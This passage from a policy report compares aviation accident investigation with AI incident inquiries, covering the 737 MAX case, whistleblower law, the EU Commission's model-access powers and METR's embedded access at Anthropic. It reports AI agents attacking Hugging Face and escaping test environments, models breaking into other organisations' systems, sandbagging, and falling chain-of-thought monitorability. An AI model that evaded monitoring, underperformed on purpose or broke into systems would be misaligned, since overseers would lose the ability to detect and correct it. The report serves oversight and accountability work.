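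More information did not prevent the second crash. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, MCAS could cause 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the MAX fleet. The agency said it lacked the data to justify grounding the aircraft and let them keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash, of an Ethiopian Airlines flight, happened three months later.

Officials' memories were also unreliable. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee that he could not recall discussing the MAX with Boeing between the two crashes. In emails from January 2019, he was arranging a call with a Boeing executive about Lion Air. The committee could not establish whether the call took place, so the emails do not prove him wrong, but they gave the committee a specific date to ask about.

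### The trial of Boeing's chief technical pilot

In October 2021 a federal grand jury indicted Mark Forkner, formerly Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737. The Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud* accused him of deceiving the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which decides how much training pilots need for a new model. Forkner had asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the manual.

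Prosecutors argued that Forkner learned about the MCAS redesign and should have told the FAA. In a chat message in November 2016, after a simulator session, he had written that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His lawyers said the message was about a malfunctioning simulator. *The Boeing 737MAX Criminal Trial* (Gerger Hennessy Martin, 2022) says his defence was that he never learned of the redesign, and adds that the FAA knew about it.

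The government had charged Forkner with six counts of fraud, but the court dismissed two before trial, according to FlightGlobal. On 23 March 2022 the jury acquitted him of the other four after less than two hours. AVweb's *Pilot Acquitted In MAX Case* suggests that the jury accepted his claim that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign. This is plausible, but American juries do not normally explain their verdicts.

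The acquittal means that prosecutors did not prove beyond reasonable doubt that Forkner committed the fraud they alleged. The jury was not asked whether Boeing gave the FAA adequate information, so the verdict does not show that it did. The verdict also does not show which of his colleagues, if any, intended to deceive the FAA, because Forkner was the only Boeing employee to face criminal charges, as Flying notes.

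Boeing had already agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement with the Justice Department, in which it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA. The admission went against Boeing's financial interest, but it also blamed two employees rather than the managers who had approved the redesign. Investigators should therefore examine a company's confession as carefully as its denials.

The case also shows the limits of punishing individuals for false statements. If the engineers who changed MCAS did not tell Forkner, who spoke to the FAA about training, the FAA could have received false information without anyone lying. The same could happen at an AI developer if one team prepares answers for a regulator while another changes the model.

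### What Congress changed in 2020

The *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to describe to the FAA the design, purpose and possible failures of any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew. They must also disclose any failure that they expect to have hazardous or catastrophic results. These requirements would have covered MCAS, whatever Boeing called it, and probably the ten-second test. The Act also stops the FAA from delegating the approval of certain critical features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave.

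Other provisions protect the employees who act for the FAA. The Act makes it unlawful to put undue pressure on them or give them work unrelated to certification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”* reports that supervisors who interfere face civil penalties and that employees have new confidential channels for reporting problems. Since January 2022 the FAA has also had to approve newly selected representatives. According to the text on CustomsMobile, it must assign its own specialists to advise representatives who approve designs, and audit each manufacturer's unit at least every seven years.

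The Act required a panel of experts to review how well these arrangements worked. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing had reorganised the management of its authorized representatives, leaving fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation. But it found that managers could still retaliate, particularly through decisions about pay and who would be laid off first. The panel also found that senior managers and other employees saw Boeing's safety culture differently.

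This evidence covers working conditions at one company, and no published work seems to measure whether manufacturers now tell the FAA more. The inspector general's audit came out two months after the Act, too early to test the law. The FAA agreed to all 14 of the audit's recommendations, but two were still open in June 2026. One called for the Aircraft Evaluation Group, the office that Forkner dealt with, to formally document its approvals.

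### Manufacturers' experts in accident investigations

After an accident, the NTSB invites organisations with relevant expertise to join the investigation as "parties". They typically include the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union. The FAA is a party by law, but the NTSB chooses the others, and an organisation it leaves out cannot appeal.

The parties' experts help examine wreckage, read flight data and establish what happened. The NTSB then analyzes the evidence independently, without the parties' direct participation. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) still allows a company to propose findings and a probable cause in writing. The Board's five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, then vote on the cause.

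The NTSB does not accept party representatives who are lawyers or who represent insurers or people claiming compensation. A company that breaks this rule can lose its status as a party, according to FindLaw. Representatives also sign a statement that they are taking part to help the safety investigation, not to prepare for a lawsuit. These rules reduce lawyers' influence when investigators most need plain technical answers. The company still has an interest in the outcome, because its engineers know that a lawsuit may follow.

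In 1999 the NTSB's chairman, Jim Hall, commissioned RAND to study the party system. Salon (1999) reported that many saw the Board's reliance on potential defendants for information as its "glaring weakness". RAND's report, *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), found that the system worked well in most circumstances, but that the parties' conflicts of interest could damage the integrity of an investigation or appear to do so. It also found that the NTSB lacked training, equipment and facilities, and had poor control of information. The report recommended strengthening the party system, and suggested letting outsiders ask the Board to reconsider a case if a lawsuit revealed new evidence.

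The Board's main argument for the system is that its staff could not maintain expertise on every aircraft part. NTSB's *The Party System* explains that about 400 employees investigate some 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, plus about 500 accidents in other forms of transport. The Board also does the analysis itself, which limits the parties' influence over the conclusions. But this protection is incomplete, because the Board can analyse only the facts it has, and a manufacturer's engineer may be the only person who knows that a relevant test exists.

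*INTEGRITY IN GOVERNMENT* (2016), a post on an aviation-law blog, goes much further than RAND. It compares manufacturers to foxes guarding a henhouse and makes the overly strong claim that they are to blame for the Board's supposed habit of nearly always finding pilot error. The 1994 crash of a USAir Boeing 737 near Pittsburgh, which killed 132 people, is a counterexample. Boeing argued that the pilots had probably used the rudder wrongly. Investigators chilled the aircraft's rudder control unit and injected hot hydraulic fluid, which made a valve jam. Boeing's engineers then found in the test data that a jam could make the rudder move opposite to the pilots' command. In 1999 the Board concluded that this had most likely happened.

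Boeing's engineers supplied a crucial fact that counted against their employer's position, and the Board was free to reject the company's explanation. One case can't show how often this happens, but it shows why investigators might want a company's engineers to help with an investigation even if they distrust the company.

### How AI investigations differ

| | Air accidents | AI incidents |
|---|---|---|
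| Physical evidence | Wreckage and flight recorders, which investigators can take into their own custody | Mostly digital records on the developer's computers |
| Engineering theory | Outsiders can often calculate what a failed part would do | No theory reliably predicts a model's behaviour from its parameters |
| Standing investigators | A permanent agency with decades of experience | Small public teams and temporary visits by outside assessors |
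| Legal powers | The NTSB can inspect evidence, demand records and question witnesses | Regulators and courts have some of these powers, but assessors such as METR have none |
| Repeating a test | Investigators can test a surviving part or reconstruct a flight in a simulator | Investigators can rerun a model many times if the developer kept it and gives them access |

Physical evidence is useful partly because the manufacturer does not choose which evidence to hand over. A flight recorder contains a continuous record that no company selected, whereas OpenAI chose the first transcripts that METR saw of the Hugging Face attack. Investigators still need to check physical evidence against other records. In the Lion Air inquiry, a mechanic submitted photographs that supposedly showed his repair of the sensor, but investigators found that the photographs were of a different aircraft.

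Digital records also have advantages. An investigator can copy a transcript exactly, and it may contain an agent's written reasoning, while a flight recorder cannot capture a pilot's thoughts. A law could require developers to send protected copies of their logs to an outside custodian as the logs are created. Investigators would then have something like a flight recorder, but the developer would still design the logging system, and someone would have to check what it left out.

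The lack of theory is harder to fix. Investigators of the Pittsburgh crash could work out how a jammed valve would move the rudder and then calculate the effect on the aircraft. OpenAI could not trace GPT-4o's flattery to its cause in this way. Aviation has some of the same problem, since the MCAS assessment depended on a prediction of human behaviour that proved wrong. But engineers knew exactly how MCAS would respond to a given sensor reading.

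Repeating a test may be easier with AI than with aircraft, because investigators can safely run hundreds of copies of an agent if they isolate them properly. They need many runs because an agent may behave differently each time. But they also need the original model, which OpenAI withheld from METR after the Hugging Face attack.

The company may also influence a repeat of the test. The Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. The FAA replied that the report contained unsubstantiated allegations. Whoever was right, investigators should decide in advance what the company's staff may tell the people taking part in a test. For an AI evaluation, a company engineer could help install the harness but have no say in how tasks are chosen or scored.

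### Which aviation rules would work for AI

Lawmakers could fairly easily adapt the 2020 Act's disclosure duty to AI. A developer would have to report any internal test in which a model caused or nearly caused serious harm, whether or not the test was on a regulator's list. It would also have to report later changes that made its earlier descriptions inaccurate. The duty would fall on the company, so a regulator would not have to prove that one employee knew everything. Lawmakers would need to define serious harm more precisely, since AI has no equivalent of aviation's long-established categories of failure.

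AI regulators could also protect the people who write safety reports from pressure, as aviation rules do for staff. Copying delegated certification would be riskier. The FAA misunderstood MCAS despite having experienced engineers and detailed technical standards. An AI regulator with fewer specialists and less settled standards would find it harder to notice when a developer's employees approved something they should have questioned.

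The NTSB's separation of facts from conclusions would suit AI investigations well. Developers' engineers could explain labels, find records and correct technical mistakes, but only the investigators would write the analysis. They would not need approval of the text from the developer's communications staff and lawyers, which OpenAI required for METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer could publicly submit its own explanation, so readers could compare it with the investigators' version.

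This would work only if the investigators had legal powers. The NTSB can remove a manufacturer from an investigation and still demand its records. If METR had excluded OpenAI's staff from the Hugging Face inquiry, it would have lost access to the evidence. A legislature could solve this by creating an AI investigation board, as some people proposed after the attack, and giving it legal powers and permanent staff.

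Such a board could also admit parties whose interests conflict with the developer's. Hugging Face had its own records of the attack and a reason to object if OpenAI understated it, much as an airline may object if a manufacturer blames its pilots. A cloud provider might hold network logs that could confirm or contradict either account. But neither company could say much about how OpenAI had trained the agents, because only current and former OpenAI employees knew.

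## Whistleblowers and former employees

Some of these employees speak without the company's permission, either as whistleblowers while they still work there or after they leave. They can tell an investigator about records that nobody outside knew to request. If an official demands "all relevant documents", the company decides what is relevant, so it helps to name specific records. Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information* cites a New York Times report of 29 September 2026 that OpenAI staff had raised concerns with executives about security and monitoring before some agents escaped their test environments. Alabama's attorney general, who has subpoenaed OpenAI, could now ask for those warnings and the executives' replies.

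Even a passing remark by a former employee can help a regulator decide what to ask. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published an open letter titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. The letter mentions that Tomek Korbak had worked on finding the root cause of a drop in "chain-of-thought monitorability" in "Astra-class models". Chain-of-thought monitorability is how well people can use a model's written reasoning to notice misbehaviour. A regulator can ask OpenAI what that work found, and could ask Korbak which models count as "Astra-class".

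Knowing what a label covers matters most when a company claims to have searched everything. If a developer says it has reviewed all its "cyber evaluations", a former engineer may know that her team logged similar tests under another name.

Former employees can also offer another interpretation of evidence that the company has already explained. Anthropic has presented the growing amount of code its AI writes as a sign of faster research. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told the New York City Council that people "do not check it that carefully anymore" (Gioino, 2026, *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*). Both accounts could be right, because checking code less carefully can help a company produce it faster.

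### Who the law protects

An employee's protection depends on where she works, what her job is and who receives her report. The last row of the table describes a bill that Congress has not passed.

| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, special clause | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's rules for developers | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague in a similar role with power to investigate | Court orders against retaliation, and lawyers' fees |
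| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | All employees in California | A breach of any law | Government agencies, managers, or a public body holding an inquiry | Damages and penalties |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, for the AI Act | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and others | A breach of the AI Act | The company or the authorities, and in some cases the public | Varies by country, but the employer must disprove retaliation |
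| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body | Reinstatement, lost pay and sometimes punitive damages |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees, and contractors | A breach of federal law, or a danger to which the company has not responded appropriately | Managers, regulators, law enforcement or Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

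The special whistleblower clause in California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) would cover someone who tests models for dangerous capabilities, but perhaps not the engineer who maintains the training logs, although she may understand them best. Kodama and Chen explain that general labour law protects her if she reports a breach of SB 53 or any other statute. If she reports conduct that is dangerous but lawful, neither provision clearly covers her.

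The reported danger must also meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, which is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A report about a break-in like the one at Australia's Medicare portal would probably not qualify unless the developer had also broken SB 53's rules.

Employees need only reasonable cause to believe what they report. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that her report probably contributed to it. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A court can order temporary protection while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order.

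Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except any accused in a report. In a small team, though, the details of a report may identify its author. Reports made to the attorney general are exempt from public-records requests, and from January 2027 the attorney general must produce an anonymised summary each year.

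According to Kodama and Chen, staff with contracts under EU law have had enforceable protection since August 2026. That excludes most people who train models in California or London. The EU's AI Office has had an online tool for anonymous reports since November 2025. Officials can send follow-up questions through a secure inbox, so they can test an account without learning who gave it. Developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice have promised not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities well-founded information about systemic risks, if that person learned it through work for the company. The promise covers contractors and applies even if no law was broken, but an individual may be unable to enforce it in court.

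New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but appears to have no whistleblower clauses. Staff in New York would rely on the state's general labour law, which is broader than SB 53's whistleblower clause in some ways because it covers individual contractors and employees in any job.

The federal bill has made little progress. U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) was introduced in the Senate on 15 May 2025 and referred to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. PolicySoup's bill tracker entry, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still listed it as in committee in July 2026.

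### Gaps in the protection

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the federal bill but want Congress to strengthen it. They point out that it would not protect the staff of outside assessors such as METR, who may notice that a developer has reported only its better results. These staff work for the assessor, which often has an unpaid partnership with the developer. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone a developer has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement. Even then, a developer could punish the assessor by not inviting it back, and an employment court would find that hard to remedy.

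The bill would protect some reports of lawful but dangerous conduct, but only if the company had failed "to appropriately respond" to the danger. A company might reasonably want a chance to fix a problem before an employee reports it to the government. Gitau and colleagues object that the bill does not define an appropriate response, so an employer could cite almost any action as a defence. They recommend deleting the condition, which existing federal whistleblower law does not contain.

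None of the American laws in the table protects an employee who goes to the press, and the federal bill does not mention public disclosure. The EU Directive protects public disclosure in limited cases, for example if the authorities have not acted in time or there is an imminent danger to the public. Gitau and colleagues propose similar conditions for the United States. Developers have a fair argument for keeping the conditions narrow, because nobody can make a security flaw or model design secret again once a newspaper has printed it.

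Many AI researchers in the United States also depend on their employer for a visa. The federal bill does not cover immigration status, so an employee might have to leave the country before winning her case.

Inviting insiders to speak does not fill these gaps. Before the October hearing, the council's speaker, Julie Menin, encouraged current and former employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially" (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). SB 53's special clause does not list city councils among the permitted recipients. California's general labour law does protect employees who testify about breaches of law before a public body holding an inquiry, but an engineer would need legal advice on whether a council in another state counts.

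### Contracts, shares and dismissals

Confidentiality agreements still bind employees after they leave, and some departing employees also sign a non-disparagement agreement, promising not to criticise the company. These contracts can silence people even when a court would not enforce them, because few employees want to pay for a lawsuit to test them. SB 53 forbids developers from making contracts that prevent the disclosures it protects. The federal bill would stop a company from enforcing such a contract after a protected disclosure, but Gitau and colleagues want it to also forbid threats to enforce one, as an existing US Securities and Exchange Commission rule does.

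In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or disclose the promise. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision, but Vox then found similar powers in company documents with his signature.

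OpenAI removed the provision, said it would not cancel vested equity, and released most former employees from their promises not to criticise it, though they still had to keep its secrets. SB 53 has since given some staff a legal right to report catastrophic risks whatever their contracts say, but it does not generally forbid agreements that stop former employees from criticising a developer in the press.

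Shares can discourage current employees from speaking out, even if they have not promised to stay silent. Employees usually gain the right to keep their shares gradually over several years, a process called vesting, and normally lose any unvested shares if they are dismissed. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Suppose an engineer has a salary of $280,000 and $1.2 million of unvested shares. If she were dismissed and won her case a year later, double back pay on her salary alone would be $560,000, less than half the value of the shares. American courts have not settled whether back pay includes unvested shares.

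The dismissals at OpenAI may have made staff even more cautious. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that security staff suspected Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni of leaking information about model designs to an outside researcher. The security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found disappearing messages on the app Signal. OpenAI fired all three a week later.

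Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and had complained internally that METR would not get enough access. He said OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." The three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Ryan Greenblatt, the outside researcher and one of METR's investigators, denies leaking any to the press.

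The public evidence does not show who is right. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* notes that OpenAI also referred to a breach of trust that the researchers had not mentioned, but the company has not described it publicly. OpenAI had fired two other researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024, and Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear what they had supposedly leaked.

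The law might offer only partial protection. SB 53 protects employees who give a qualifying warning to a manager, but its permitted recipients do not include outside assessors such as METR. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He wants companies to adopt clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, including the design of its models.

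### Testimony to the New York City Council

On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council heard from three former employees of AI developers and four company witnesses. The council was considering ten AI bills, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*. One proposal would let whistleblowers receive part of the fines that companies pay, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Coxon volunteered to testify. The council subpoenaed Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, and Kokotajlo. A subpoena can help even a willing witness who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

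The table sorts some of their statements, as Gioino reported them, by how the witness could have known.

| Witness | What he saw or did | What he inferred or learned from others | What he predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, formerly of OpenAI and Anthropic | His last work at Anthropic was an effort to "automate" himself | AI writes most of the code at these companies, and people check it less carefully | Humanity is more likely than not to lose control of AI |
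| Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI | No specific event from his time at OpenAI | The agents that attacked Hugging Face had reasonable scores on alignment tests, and OpenAI took days to find out about the attack | Developers will become much worse at noticing misaligned models |
| Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind | He sent the laboratory's head, Demis Hassabis, 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures for a Pentagon deal | Two policy executives never finished evaluating them before Google signed | The chance of an AI takeover is roughly one in three |

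Coxon probably saw some careless checking himself, but he could not have seen it at every company. Turner's account is the easiest to check. The council could request the 25 pages, the accompanying messages and the contract's date, then ask the two executives, Allan Dafoe and Owen Larter, how far they had got. Even if Turner is right about the delay, he may be wrong about the reason for it.

Kokotajlo had left OpenAI two years before the Hugging Face attack, so he was interpreting published evidence as a specialist. He is right about the timing, since OpenAI found signs of its agents' involvement a week after the attack ended. The council should weigh his interpretation as it would any outside expert's.

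Regulators cannot use records to confirm the predictions in the same way. Balesni had separately put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10%. These estimates concern slightly different events, but they vary enough to suggest that working at a developer does not settle how likely such outcomes are. A regulator can reasonably treat the estimates as a sign that well-informed people are worried, without adopting any of the figures.

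The company witnesses testified under oath, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026). Anthropic sent the head of a technical team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, while the other three companies sent people in policy roles. When Menin asked them to quantify the worst-case risk, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she did not know and that even a 1% chance would be unacceptable. She also said she had not been involved in the decision to fire the researchers and pointed to OpenAI's policies against retaliation when asked about them, according to Dugan, in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. Her answer could not help the council decide between the two accounts.

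The format also made it hard to question anyone closely. BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026) lists 106 speakers in just over ten hours, an average of less than six minutes each. But the published transcript lets investigators compare the witnesses' exact words with records they obtain later.

### How far to trust such accounts

A former employee usually saw only part of the company. A researcher who tested one model may not know that another team repeated her test with a better harness, or that managers fixed a problem after she reported it. Witnesses who speak for the company can also have gaps in their knowledge, as Boeing's chief project engineer did when he approved the redesign of MCAS. Investigators can reduce this problem by asking each witness who else would know, and by not assuming that one team's experience was typical of the whole company.

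Former employees' technical knowledge goes out of date quickly. Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, cannot describe from experience how it trains the agents it uses in 2026. But many inquiries concern past events, and someone who left that year could still be the best witness to OpenAI's deletion of book datasets in 2022. Former employees may also remember where the company kept its records and who was in charge of them.

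Companies can fairly point out that many of these witnesses are campaigning for something. Wang signed a petition asking the US government to control the pace of AI development, and Coxon has become a prominent advocate of regulation. Dismissed employees may also want to clear their names. These witnesses' views may have influenced what they noticed, or may equally have resulted from it. Because their interests often oppose the company's, they are a useful source of leads, which investigators can follow up by looking for documents that do not depend on the witnesses' opinions.

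Three witnesses cannot represent the thousands of people who work for developers, and satisfied employees have little reason to testify. Korbak and colleagues report that the petition had 394 signatures from OpenAI staff, but signing it shows agreement with a policy and does not confirm any event. How many employees agree matters for a general claim such as "staff are afraid to speak", which an investigator could test with an anonymous survey. It matters less for a claim that a particular warning exists, because one witness with a copy is enough.

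Developers' legitimate secrets are a strong reason to control who receives a disclosure, but a weak reason to prevent disclosure to a regulator that can keep it confidential. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act already protects people from liability for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of law, but it does not stop the company from dismissing them.

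### Testing an unsolicited account

An investigator should ask the company to preserve a broad class of records before mentioning any particular one. If only three people knew about a file, a request for it by name could expose the source. The investigator can then test the source's account in five steps, shown here with Coxon's statement that people no longer check AI-written code carefully.

1. **Fix the date of knowledge.** Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026. The investigator should ask which months and teams he is describing, and whether the practice changed while he was there.
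2. **Separate first-hand knowledge from hearsay.** Coxon can describe the code he reviewed and how colleagues reviewed his. If he heard about another team at lunch, the investigator should note who told him and speak to that person.
3. **Look for matching records.** Code-review systems normally record who approved a change, when, and with what comments. A sample from before and after the spread of coding agents would show whether reviews became shorter. It would not prove that they became worse, so the investigator should also compare how many faults staff found later.
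4. **Find a second witness.** This should be someone who saw the same work and has not discussed the account with Coxon. Two people repeating the same rumour count as one source.
5. **Get the company's answer.** Anthropic might reply that automated tests or a second AI model now catch faults that human reviewers used to miss. The investigator should ask for the results that support this, show them to Coxon if confidentiality allows, and record any point on which the two sides still disagree.

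## Direct access, appointed experts and the regulator's own staff

An investigator could test Coxon's statement about careless code review more easily by looking in Anthropic's review system than by asking the company for a sample. Few investigators have had such access. The European Commission has had the power to demand similar access to the models themselves since August 2026, and in October Anthropic voluntarily gave a team from METR access much like an employee's.

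### What the European Commission may demand

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model, but the Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office can evaluate a model to check whether the developer complies with the Act, if the documents and answers it has already obtained are insufficient. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger from the most capable models that could affect the whole EU, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

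The Commission set out the practical details on 20 July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Each decision must state what the developer has to make available, on what conditions and by when. It can also set a minimum speed so that a slow connection does not spoil the tests. The table's first column lists the main kinds of access in the regulation. The other two columns are inferences from how AI systems work.

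| Access | What officials could find out for themselves | What they would still have to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The interface that customers' programs use | How the model performs on the Commission's own tests | Whether staff have a better harness or a stronger version |
| Model weights (the parameters) | How the model behaves after further training, and what happens inside it as it works | Which part of the original training caused a behaviour |
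| Source code | What a grader or harness does | Which version staff used on a given date, and why they changed it |
| The computers that host the model | Which filters and monitors surround it | How staff responded to earlier alerts |
| Inspecting and changing the system's state during a run | How an agent reacts if someone pauses it and alters its memory | Whether its training included similar situations |

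Weights would be especially useful if officials suspected sandbagging. They could train a copy of the model on a few correct answers, and a large jump in its score would suggest that the model already had the ability but had not been using it. METR relied partly on OpenAI's assurances about sandbagging when it evaluated GPT-5.

The Commission can ask for "all levels of access granted to employees", and the developer must not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. If OpenAI's researchers had a private harness that doubled a model's score, officials could demand to use it. But they would first have to learn that it existed, probably from an engineer, and the regulation adds no power to interview staff. To get emails about why staff left out a test, officials would have to use their separate power to request documents.

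The Commission can also require the developer to disable logging of the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. With those logs, a developer could work out what worried the officials and prepare its staff's answers, or adjust the model before the tests ended. But the logs would also help the developer notice if somebody copied the weights or set up a test wrongly. Without them, the Commission would need to keep its own careful record, or nobody could retrace its results.

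A developer that refuses access can be fined. Christoph puts the maximum at 1% of worldwide turnover, but Article 101 of the Act allows up to 3%.

No evaluation under Article 92 appears to be public so far. The Commission would normally start one to check compliance only after the answers to the binding requests of August 2026 had proved insufficient. It could also have started one without announcing it.

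### Experts who test for the Commission

The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can find them through an open call, keep a standing list, choose members of the scientific panel directly, or use its ordinary purchasing procedure.

To judge whether an expert is independent, the Commission must consider any shared ownership, management, personnel or resources, and any contracts with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider whether it has appointed the expert before. The expert must declare any interests and protect the developer's secrets.

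The Commission only has to take these ties into account, so a recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. It may need this flexibility, because METR had agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, and most other assessors who have seen a developer's internal records probably have similar ones. The Commission would lose much of the available experience if it excluded them all, but accepting them would mean relying on people who may need the same developer's permission for their next project. The 12-month period does not fully solve this problem, because an expert whose last contract ended 13 months ago may be hoping for another.

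A developer can submit "reasoned observations" if it believes an expert does not meet the criteria, but it has no veto. The Commission may dismiss the expert on this ground only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet them. This threshold makes it harder for a developer to remove an expert for asking awkward questions.

The developer can dispute the substance later if the Commission reaches preliminary findings that could lead to a fine. It then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, and the reply must be correct, complete and not misleading. The Commission can also reopen a case that it closed because of misleading information, so the company could face renewed proceedings if officials had accepted an engineer's false explanation.

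### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's agreements with METR show how much access a developer may grant when the law doesn't require it. In September 2026, Anthropic engaged METR to investigate the four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. The Straits Times reported that METR could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR could also talk to employees, and Anthropic would allow them to share confidential information. The agreement ran for eight weeks and could be extended if both sides agreed.

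These terms are broader than those METR had at OpenAI, which restricted the dates and subjects of the Hugging Face inquiry. Permission to share confidential information matters because without it an engineer must decide for each question whether answering would break her contract. Permission does not oblige her to answer, and she may still want to protect her colleagues.

An eight-week period starting at the announcement would have ended in early November. The list of updates on METR's website included no report on the incidents by 23 November, but that list omits some of METR's larger publications, so the inquiry may have finished. METR's report of 5 November on how AI speeds up Anthropic's research came from a separate project, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

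Anthropic announced a further arrangement on 15 October, and CNA reported that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. People who work in an office every day pick up its vocabulary and can ask small questions as they arise.

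NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Keeping customers' data private is reasonable, but it prevents METR from checking how models behave in real conversations. The exclusion for privileged material could also keep METR from seeing an investigation that Anthropic's lawyers had commissioned.

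Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted information.

The two sides seem to have settled these terms late. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that the article did not accurately describe all its discussions. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

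Both companies worried that embedded evaluators could take secrets to competitors. One proposal was for company staff to observe the evaluators, but engineers would probably speak less freely in front of an observer. Another would bar evaluators from working inside two developers at once, which would protect secrets but make it harder to compare the companies.

METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is starting in the lowest tier by reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will then consider giving it more access and freedom to publish. This system gives new evaluators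 a reason to avoid offending Anthropic, though a company may sensibly want to build trust before it shares its secrets.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Those examiners work for a public authority with legal powers, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, in Global Security Mag, quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who argues that six people cannot audit a leading developer and that banks get larger teams with rotating staff.

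Krell has a point about the volume of records. If METR's six employees divided up the 141,006 test sessions in Anthropic's first review and spent ten minutes on each, they would need almost 98 weeks of full-time work. They can use AI and random samples to save time, but they will also ask insiders where to look, and the answers will influence what they find.

### OpenAI's matching pledge

Sam Altman pledged in September 2026 that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI had already tried a limited version of this that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents.

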